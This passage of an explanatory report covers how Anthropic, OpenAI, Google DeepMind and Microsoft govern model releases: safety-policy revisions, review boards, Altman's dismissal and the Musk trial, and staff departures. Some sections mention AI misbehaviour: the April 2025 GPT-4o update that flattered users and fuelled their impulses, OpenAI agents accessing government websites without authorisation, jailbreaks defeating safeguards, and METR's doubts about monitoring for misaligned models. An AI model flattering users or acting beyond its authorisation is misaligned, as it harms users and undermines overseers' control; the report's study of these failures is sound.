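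The safeguards have lasted and Anthropic still promises to maintain them, but the written requirement did not ensure that they were fully working. In August 2026, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, the company revised its past rating of chemical and biological risk upward as a result.

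On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that Opus 4 would have to meet. The standard described the kinds of thieves the company must be able to stop. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning unusually skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

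Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards) than from theft. It said few employees could steal the weights, so excluding them from the requirement made little difference to the risk. This is a reasonable argument about probabilities, but a single thief who published the weights would give everyone permanent access to an unguarded model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the company for weakening the requirement so soon before it applied. Outsiders can't tell whether Opus 4 would have failed the old standard, and so whether Anthropic avoided a delay by changing it in a footnote.

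### ChatGPT agent and OpenAI's clause about rivals

Two months later, OpenAI gave its first High rating in biology to ChatGPT agent, which launched on 17 July 2025 and could browse websites, run code and complete tasks on a virtual computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but rated it High as a precaution. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added an automated monitor to flag conversations about biology and a second to examine the flagged answers, and warned that it might suspend accounts. Testers from Britain's AI Security Institute found several jailbreaks that worked on a wide range of dangerous requests, which gave OpenAI a chance to block them.

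Subscribers got the product with extra monitoring, and it was more likely to refuse requests about biology. OpenAI had said publicly in June that it expected its upcoming models to reach the High threshold, so it too had time to prepare, and it missed no announced date. The European Union's duties on developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August, sixteen days after the launch, so the rating followed an internal norm. OpenAI has not published what the monitoring cost.

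The first version of OpenAI's framework barred the company from releasing a model that still scored High with safeguards in place. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped scoring models after safeguards and began judging whether the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The two tests may usually lead to the same decision, but the second has no fixed threshold that outsiders can check, and it leaves more to the judgement of the people who approve the launch.

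Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to subscribers of its most expensive plan on 1 August and reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for help with such weapons. Within about ten weeks, all three developers had a model near a similar threshold, and all three released theirs with added safeguards.

OpenAI did delay one release that summer, its open-weight model. On 11 July, Altman postponed it from the following week to allow more safety tests. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, concluded that even this version did not reach the High threshold, and published the weights on 5 August, about three weeks late. It is unsurprising that OpenAI delayed this release, since published weights cannot be recalled.

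OpenAI's April 2025 revision also says the company may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

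The clause drew criticism because it makes OpenAI's standard depend partly on its least careful competitor. Anthropic already had a similar exception. Williams and Freund found a footnote in its 2023 policy that allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the company broadened this to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This was looser than OpenAI's clause in one respect, because OpenAI's applies only after a rival has released something.

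### How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures in place to keep the risks acceptably low. Keeping that promise would require the company to stop whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, omits that sentence. It lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do, and a more demanding set that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommended safeguards, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

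Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically accelerate research. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong protections, it will wait until its own are as good. Neither promise covers a situation in which some rivals press ahead with weak safeguards, which Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite.

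Because of the earlier escape clause, the policy changed less in practice than in wording. Williams and Freund describe the revision as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The difference still matters because the company previously had to justify going ahead, whereas now somebody has to show that a condition for stopping applies.

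Anthropic's main argument was that the risk to society depends on every developer. If the careful ones stopped and the others didn't, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also said that some of the safeguards it would eventually need were beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in as models became more dangerous, but American policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth.

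Another difficulty was that the tests were inconclusive. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biological tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study finished, more powerful models were available. This uncertainty explains why Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent both received their safeguards as a precaution. It also weakens the original idea that a threshold would serve as an alarm and persuade other companies and governments to act.

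Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also rewrote its policy because the old version gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained the company's reasoning at length.

Their own first reaction was negative, because they thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might weaken their frameworks without adding anything in return. They viewed the change more favourably after studying it more closely, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. On balance, they preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can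 use, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with dates.

But Anthropic sets those goals and judges whether it has met them. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, for instance, Anthropic reported that on 6 October 2026 it had completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. The goal was to match or beat the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and Anthropic made the comparison itself. Williams and Freund argued that the company could have promised more without much expense, such as a minimum budget for the roadmap or board approval before it deployed its most capable models.

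### Whether a policy its author can rewrite is binding

Critics argue that a company is not bound by a rule it can change whenever it likes. Anthropic's public record of its revisions gives this argument considerable support, though not every change loosened the policy.

| Version | Effective | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy | – |
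| 2.0 | October 2024 | Full testing every six months instead of three; a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive unaided becomes a prompt for more tests; new threshold for automated AI research | Mixed |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; research threshold split in two; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | More kinds of insider excluded from the security standard | Looser |
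| 3.0 | February 2026 | Commitment to pause dropped; Risk Reports and Roadmap added | Looser on safeguards, tighter on disclosure |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Research threshold clarified; freedom to pause stated explicitly | Little change |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Trust may demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Threshold for new biological weapons now requires a model to replace scarce experts, but covers somewhat smaller disasters | Mixed |
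| 3.4 | July 2026 | Research threshold revised; complete Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all cleared staff; redactions must be disclosed | Mixed |

The timing of some changes is more troubling than their content. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy. It had still done some of this work for Opus 4.6 by publishing a report on the model's sabotage risk, but it no longer had to make such a case for later models.

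Something similar had happened on a smaller scale in 2024, when Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. It admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and the new version of the policy doubled the interval between rounds. It also admitted that some tests could not establish the numerical safety margin the policy required, and replaced that margin with a more general requirement. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk, which seems right, and it makes little sense to keep a rule that nobody knows how to follow. But in both cases the company resolved a failure to comply by relaxing the requirement.

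A kinder explanation is that nobody can define a threshold well until a model is near it, so most serious edits will come just before they matter. Anthropic has also published every version with a record of changes, which makes each retreat visible. Williams and Freund reported that some people lost trust in the company over version 3.0, but this was not enough to prevent the change.

As critics say, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not bind the company as a contract or statute would. It has influenced Anthropic mainly where compliance was manageable. Anthropic built the ASL-3 safeguards, which it could do alone at reasonable expense, but withdrew the commitment to pause before it could stop a launch. Several governments now require developers to publish safety frameworks, which has complicated the legal position. Anthropic addresses those requirements in a separate document and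 still calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

### What outside reviewers found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports that Anthropic published in 2026. In the February report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim.

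Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covered models in use by mid-July. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and supported the estimate with a chain of eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly. Later claims concern the chances that training produced hidden bad goals and that monitoring would catch the resulting behaviour.

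Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

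This matters because a framework is supposed to keep people safe after models become dangerous. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe would be safe under any policy, or without one. If METR is right, we can infer little about the next model from the low rating in August, and Anthropic will need better evidence about its safeguards as capabilities grow.

METR called its review relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the company's comments. Such a veto still makes a review weaker protection, because readers would never hear of a review that was suppressed. METR expected different terms for its future work.

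METR had much more access for its next review, which covered automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

This threshold concerns AI that speeds up its own development. In version 3.4, Anthropic counts it as met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and better methods together normally make training nine times more effective each year, a doubled pace would make it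 81 times (9 × 9) more effective in a year.

Anthropic had reported in August that the acceleration was below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations nevertheless leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. The obligations depend on whether a model crosses the threshold, even though a model just under it is hardly safer than one just over it.

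Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and it disclosed the next step in filings to the American securities regulator. On 2 November it warned that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had done so, based on what it expected from future models and not on what current models had done. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said, with some uncertainty, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. This is compatible with the 10 November filing, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's rate of progress.

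Williams and Freund treat the threshold in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as the successor to the higher of the two research thresholds in version 2.2, although Anthropic has since revised the definition twice. For a model at that level, version 2.2 required, at a minimum, security strong enough to stop theft by a hostile state, and Anthropic had to pause if it could not provide it. Under version 3.4, that standard is a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic itself must pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish the results with an outside review.

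Twenty days later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had still decided to delay training its next-generation model by at least six weeks, to improve alignment and make the weights harder to steal. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, were moving from the teams that build models to safety and security work, and that dozens had already moved. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

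The effect on customers is less clear. Nolan describes a delay to training, which would make a future product late. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which could also keep a finished model from the public. Existing products stayed on sale in either case.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented Anthropic's actions as voluntary first steps towards legislation he wants, including limits on how fast AI may be used to build better AI. He proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The company was also under pressure. More than 100 people had protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition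 organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

The delay is some evidence against the critics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the company's share prospectus in October that it would not slow frontier AI development on its own. Within five weeks it was doing so, at least briefly. It is too early to judge how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Six weeks could matter a lot in a close race, but Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, so investors do not seem to have expected a serious loss.

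Anthropic may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January. Amodei hopes to formalise the voluntary steps over time. When Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, however, the policy was still version 3.4, from July, and neither the six-week delay nor the 14-day wait was a written rule.

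## Review boards and directors with power over releases

A developer can rewrite its own safety policy, but it may find the policy harder to ignore if a review board or directors can stop a launch. OpenAI has tried this with a joint review board with Microsoft, a nonprofit board above the business and, since 2024, a safety committee of directors. Two state attorneys general have since given that committee legal backing. Anthropic has a trust that elects most of its board.

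### How an internal veto works

A reviewing body can stop a launch only if it receives the model before release, so the company needs a rule about what triggers a review. The trigger may be a new model or a certain level of ability. A rule that covers only new models can miss an update to an existing one, even when the update changes how a product behaves for millions of people.

Reviewers who build the product understand it best but often have the most to lose from a delay. Outside directors are freer to object, but they know only what the staff show them. They need at least the test results, the known faults and the doubts of anyone who tested the model.

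The company must also decide who can overrule the reviewers. If the chief executive can reject their conclusion, the reviewers are advisers, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. They have a veto only if the launch must wait until they agree or a higher body overrules them.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft has worked with OpenAI since 2019 and builds products on its models, so either company could release a new model to the public. In 2021 they set up the Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. According to a paper Microsoft wrote for the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its use in a later product.

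Staff prepared detailed files for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The files covered adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and outside evaluations where appropriate. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of each finished product, since filters and limits added at that stage can change the risk. In describing the board, Microsoft did not name the members or explain what would happen if the two companies disagreed.

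Microsoft noted that the two companies had created the board well before any regulation or outside commitment called for one. The board was therefore an internal norm that they shared.

Microsoft ignored that norm in 2022. In a 2024 letter to Altman, the American legislators Warren and Trahan wrote that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in a new version of its Bing search engine in India before the safety board approved the model. Microsoft first denied this, then reversed its position after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

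Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a longer account that The New Yorker published in April 2026. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead without clearance. According to the summary, nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time, which is hard to reconcile with this advice unless it came from more junior staff. The summary dates Microsoft's admission to 2026, but Warren and Trahan had already reported it.

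Bing users in India unknowingly received a model the board had not approved. No known law required the approval, and the only documented consequence for Microsoft was embarrassment when the story came out more than a year later. In its 2023 paper, Microsoft assured the British government that the board had reviewed several frontier models, "including GPT-4". That could be true if the board reviewed GPT-4 after the India test, but a reader would not have guessed that the test came first.

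Tasha McCauley, who had joined OpenAI's board in 2018, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it, according to Madhyamam Online. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, described the breach as "kind of completely ignored".

Even when the joint safety board reviewed a release, directors had trouble learning what it had decided. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a meeting in the winter of 2022 at which Altman told the directors that the board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. If this account is right, the directors could not rely on the safety board as a check on Altman, because they heard about its decisions from him.

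### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

Much of the evidence about the next dispute comes from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, held in federal court in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million and later started a competitor, xAI. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the organisation's charitable mission to enrich themselves.

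OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 with more recent knowledge, in November 2023. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer concerns what directors should tolerate and is not evidence that OpenAI skipped the review.

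Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, gave more direct evidence in a video deposition. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. She had checked with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, and found that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026). These reports do not name the model, but it was probably the one Molo meant.

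Accounts differ on whether the board then reviewed the model. TokenFeed, a website and a much weaker source than a court transcript, says Murati made sure it did. If so, the review took place because one executive did not take another's word for it. In Molo's version, OpenAI released the model without any review. Neither account suggests that the board delayed GPT-4 Turbo or changed it for users.

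Murati now runs a rival AI company, which gives her a reason to criticise Altman. But she testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023, so a grudge alone does not explain her evidence. Her check with Kwon shows that the two men's accounts differed, but not whether Altman lied or had misunderstood his lawyers.

OpenAI could have reasonably argued for a lighter review. A cheaper version of a model the board has already examined may pose few new risks, and fully reviewing every variant would waste the reviewers' time. However, the person who wants to launch the product should not decide whether it is exempt. A short written opinion from the legal department would have prevented the dispute.

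### The directors and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the business and could dismiss its chief executive, but it had less control over individual launches. Toner testified that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

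Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her evidence alone would deserve caution, but on this point it agrees with Toner's. OpenAI may not have thought of ChatGPT as a major release, since it launched it as a research preview and had only two weeks to prepare after Altman ordered a competitor to Claude. That would explain why nobody told the board, but a board offers little protection when managers decide which launches are important enough to mention.

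McCauley told the jury that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the board acted.

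The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. It did not cite a dangerous model or withdraw any product. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg. Murati, whom the board had briefly made interim chief executive, testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she had worried that their replacements lacked similar safety experience.

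OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they could not keep him out, because the staff refused to work without him and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Any later director who wants to block a launch that the chief executive wants has to consider whether the same thing would happen.

Employees might not have reacted the same way if the board had delayed one product by a month and published its reasons, a much smaller step than dismissing a popular leader with little explanation. The board never tried this, so the crisis is weak evidence about how employees would have responded. It does show that the power to dismiss a chief executive is a clumsy way to control releases, since directors cannot apply it to a single model.

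### OpenAI's answers and the verdict

Altman denied the accusations of dishonesty. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom, he said that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings". He acknowledged a breakdown of trust and a big difference of opinion. He also testified that Microsoft could commercialise only what OpenAI itself commercialised, so Microsoft would not get any research that OpenAI held back for safety reasons. That describes what the contract allows, but in India Microsoft already had the model and used it without waiting for approval.

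OpenAI also called as a witness Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who joined its board in August 2024 and leads its safety committee. Kolter said that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety and that, in his experience, the company had not put profit first. He is well placed to know about the period since he joined, but the India test, the GPT-4 Turbo dispute and Altman's dismissal came earlier. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* concluded that neither side had told a reassuring story about AI governance.

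On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

The court decided the case on the time limit, so it did not determine whether Altman had misled Murati or the directors, or whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review. Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The decision imposed no new duty on OpenAI to review its models and did not find that its reviews had been adequate.

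### GPT-4o and the week of testing

OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024) reported that safety staff had felt pressure to rush the tests for catastrophic risks to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders, according to three people familiar with the launch. One source said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

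These sources were anonymous, but a member of the team responsible for the tests confirmed part of their account. This person said that a single week had been enough time to complete the tests, though the schedule was tight, and that the team was rethinking its approach. An OpenAI spokeswoman denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

OpenAI's system card, published that August, rated GPT-4o a medium risk overall, a level at which the company's framework allowed release. No public evidence shows that a longer review would have reached a different result. But a review rushed to meet a fixed date leaves no time to repair a serious fault, so reviewers who find one must ask their leaders to cancel a planned event. This makes it much harder for reviewers to block a release, even if they formally keep the power to do so.

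OpenAI released GPT-4o on the announced day, and no American law required it to test the model for longer. In June, however, it postponed the first trial of GPT-4o's new voice mode by a month, partly to improve the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content. It also needed the time to prepare its computers for the expected demand, so the delay does not show whether OpenAI would have postponed the feature for safety reasons alone.

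### The flattering update of April 2025

The next failure was an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively agreeable. It praised bad ideas and, as OpenAI later admitted, could validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published an unusually frank explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

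Developers refine a chatbot by giving it numerical rewards for good answers, so it learns to produce more of them. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People often like agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been keeping flattery under control.

OpenAI then ran automated tests of the update's ability and safety, had experienced staff try it, and gave it to a small share of users to compare their reactions with those of people on the old version. The automated results looked good and the users seemed to like it. No test measured flattery, but some of the staff who tried the update said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

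OpenAI relied on favourable metrics over testers' impressions when it released the model, and later described this as "the wrong call". The testers had not identified flattery as the problem, and a company that stopped for every vague warning would release very little. But the metrics were based partly on users' approval, which a flattering model is good at winning, and the testers' doubts were the only evidence without this weakness.

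OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because moving all the traffic at once could have made the service unstable.

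OpenAI gave users their old model back after a few days and kept the faulty update off the market. It cited no legal duty. The rollback caused some embarrassment and took engineering time, but OpenAI did not have to give up a product or an important ability. It could act this fast only because it hosted the model. The rollback did not settle wider complaints about GPT-4o, and these later led to lawsuits.

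OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and user trials looked good. It added an early trial that users could opt into and began building tests for flattery.

### The Safety and Security Committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman among its members. He left it that September, when Kolter became chair. OpenAI said then that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee and the full board could delay a release until OpenAI had addressed their concerns. This gave the directors a power over individual launches that the 2023 board had lacked in practice. Nothing in OpenAI's account of the update that made its chatbot flatter users suggests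 that the committee considered it, but a change to a chatbot's personality may not have counted as a major release.

The committee gained legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities. They could demand conditions because OpenAI needed them not to oppose the reorganisation.

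Under the agreed terms, the committee remains part of the nonprofit. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he may attend all the company's board meetings and see the information that board receives about AI safety decisions, according to Fortune (2025). The committee's other three members, including Paul Nakasone, a former head of US Cyber Command, also sit on OpenAI's board.

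Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. They also limited OpenAI's freedom to remove those powers. Before October 2025 the board could have dissolved the committee for its own reasons, but now an attorney general could object and go to court. The agreements oblige OpenAI to keep the committee and its authority, but they do not force the members to use that authority. If the members approve a dangerous model after a careless review, it may be hard to show that anyone has broken the agreements.

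No public evidence shows that the committee has ever stopped a release. Kolter declined to say whether it had, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. The committee may have obtained changes in private, and a company that expects an objection may fix a model before the committee sees it. Outsiders cannot credit the committee with such changes while they remain undisclosed.

*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk that the model would take unauthorised actions. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

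Customers had to wait for the new model, and OpenAI gave up whatever an earlier launch would have earned. The company cited no legal duty, but it was under political pressure. It had recently disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The committee may have taken part in the decision, but OpenAI publicly credited the researchers.

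### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced the details of its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect directors through a special class of shares. The trust was meant to give people who would not profit from a launch some influence over those who would.

Anthropic's trustees have mostly indirect influence over releases. If they disliked a release, they could choose different directors, who could then replace the chief executive, but that would take far longer than a launch. The company's safety policy gives the trustees a direct say only when the case for a release relies heavily on what rivals would do anyway.

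The trust is not publicly known to have stopped a release. Anthropic presented the restriction of Mythos Preview as the company's own decision, and Amodei announced the training delay of November 2026. The trustees may have encouraged both, but they have not had to show publicly whether they could impose a delay on executives who opposed it.

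## Staff objections, resignations and disclosures

Directors and trustees depend on employees to tell them what is wrong with a model. Employees usually know first, but few have formal power over a launch. Those who disagree with a release can object beforehand, resign, or tell people outside the company.

### What has to happen for a product to change

A staff objection can stop a launch only if it reaches someone with the power to do so in time, and that person thinks the concern justifies stopping. Before OpenAI released an update that made its model flattering, some testers said the model seemed slightly off, but the company relied on its favourable metrics. In September 2026, concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers led the company to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

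A large company can usually replace the work of one employee who resigns. A resignation can still affect a launch if the product depends on that person or if managers fear that many others will follow. OpenAI employees' threat to resign en masse helped Sam Altman get his job back in November 2023, but there is no public record of a similar group threatening to resign over a model.

Telling outsiders helps only if they have some power over the company, as regulators, courts, large customers and investors do, and if they hear in time. A former OpenAI employee forced Microsoft to admit that it had tested GPT-4 in India without approval, but the test had ended long before.

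### Departures and the launches that followed

| Date | Who left | What the company did next | Any launch delayed, altered or cancelled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to early 2021 | Dario Amodei and the other OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic | OpenAI dropped the waiting list for its GPT-3 API in November 2021 | None known |
| December 2020 | Timnit Gebru, co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team | Google demonstrated its chatbot LaMDA in May 2021 but did not release it | No known link |
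| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which OpenAI then dissolved | OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, in September | GPT-4o's voice mode came a month late, with no known link to the departures |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which OpenAI then dissolved | OpenAI released the full o1 and the video generator Sora in December | None known |
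| January 2025 (announced) | Steven Adler, a safety researcher at OpenAI | OpenAI released o3-mini the same month | None known |
| January 2026 | Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, whom the company fired | OpenAI kept working on an adult mode for ChatGPT that she had opposed | OpenAI shelved the adult mode in March, after many others had also objected |
| October 2026 | Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI fired from its safety staff | By late November OpenAI had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases | None known |

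Nobody has shown that any of these departures by itself delayed or altered a launch. This is weaker evidence that they had no effect than it may seem, because a company has little reason to admit that a resignation changed its plans. People may also leave only after losing the argument about a product, so the launch they objected to has often already happened.

Google managers wanted Gebru to withdraw a research paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. Google said it had accepted her resignation, and she said it had fired her. Google kept its chatbots from the general public for about two more years, though probably for other reasons. Some of its engineers eventually left because it would not release the chatbots.

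The departure of Anthropic's founders had no documented effect on OpenAI's launches either. They took their views about release to a new company and withheld the first Claude there, so leaving did change a release decision, though for a product that did not exist when they left.

The departures of May 2024 had the clearest effect on how OpenAI is run. The company had set up the Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, but Fortune (2024) reported that it failed to give the team the computing power it had promised. Sutskever and Leike left the same week OpenAI announced GPT-4o. Two weeks later, OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee, which VentureBeat described as an attempt to meet safety concerns on the company's own terms.

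### OpenAI's exit agreements

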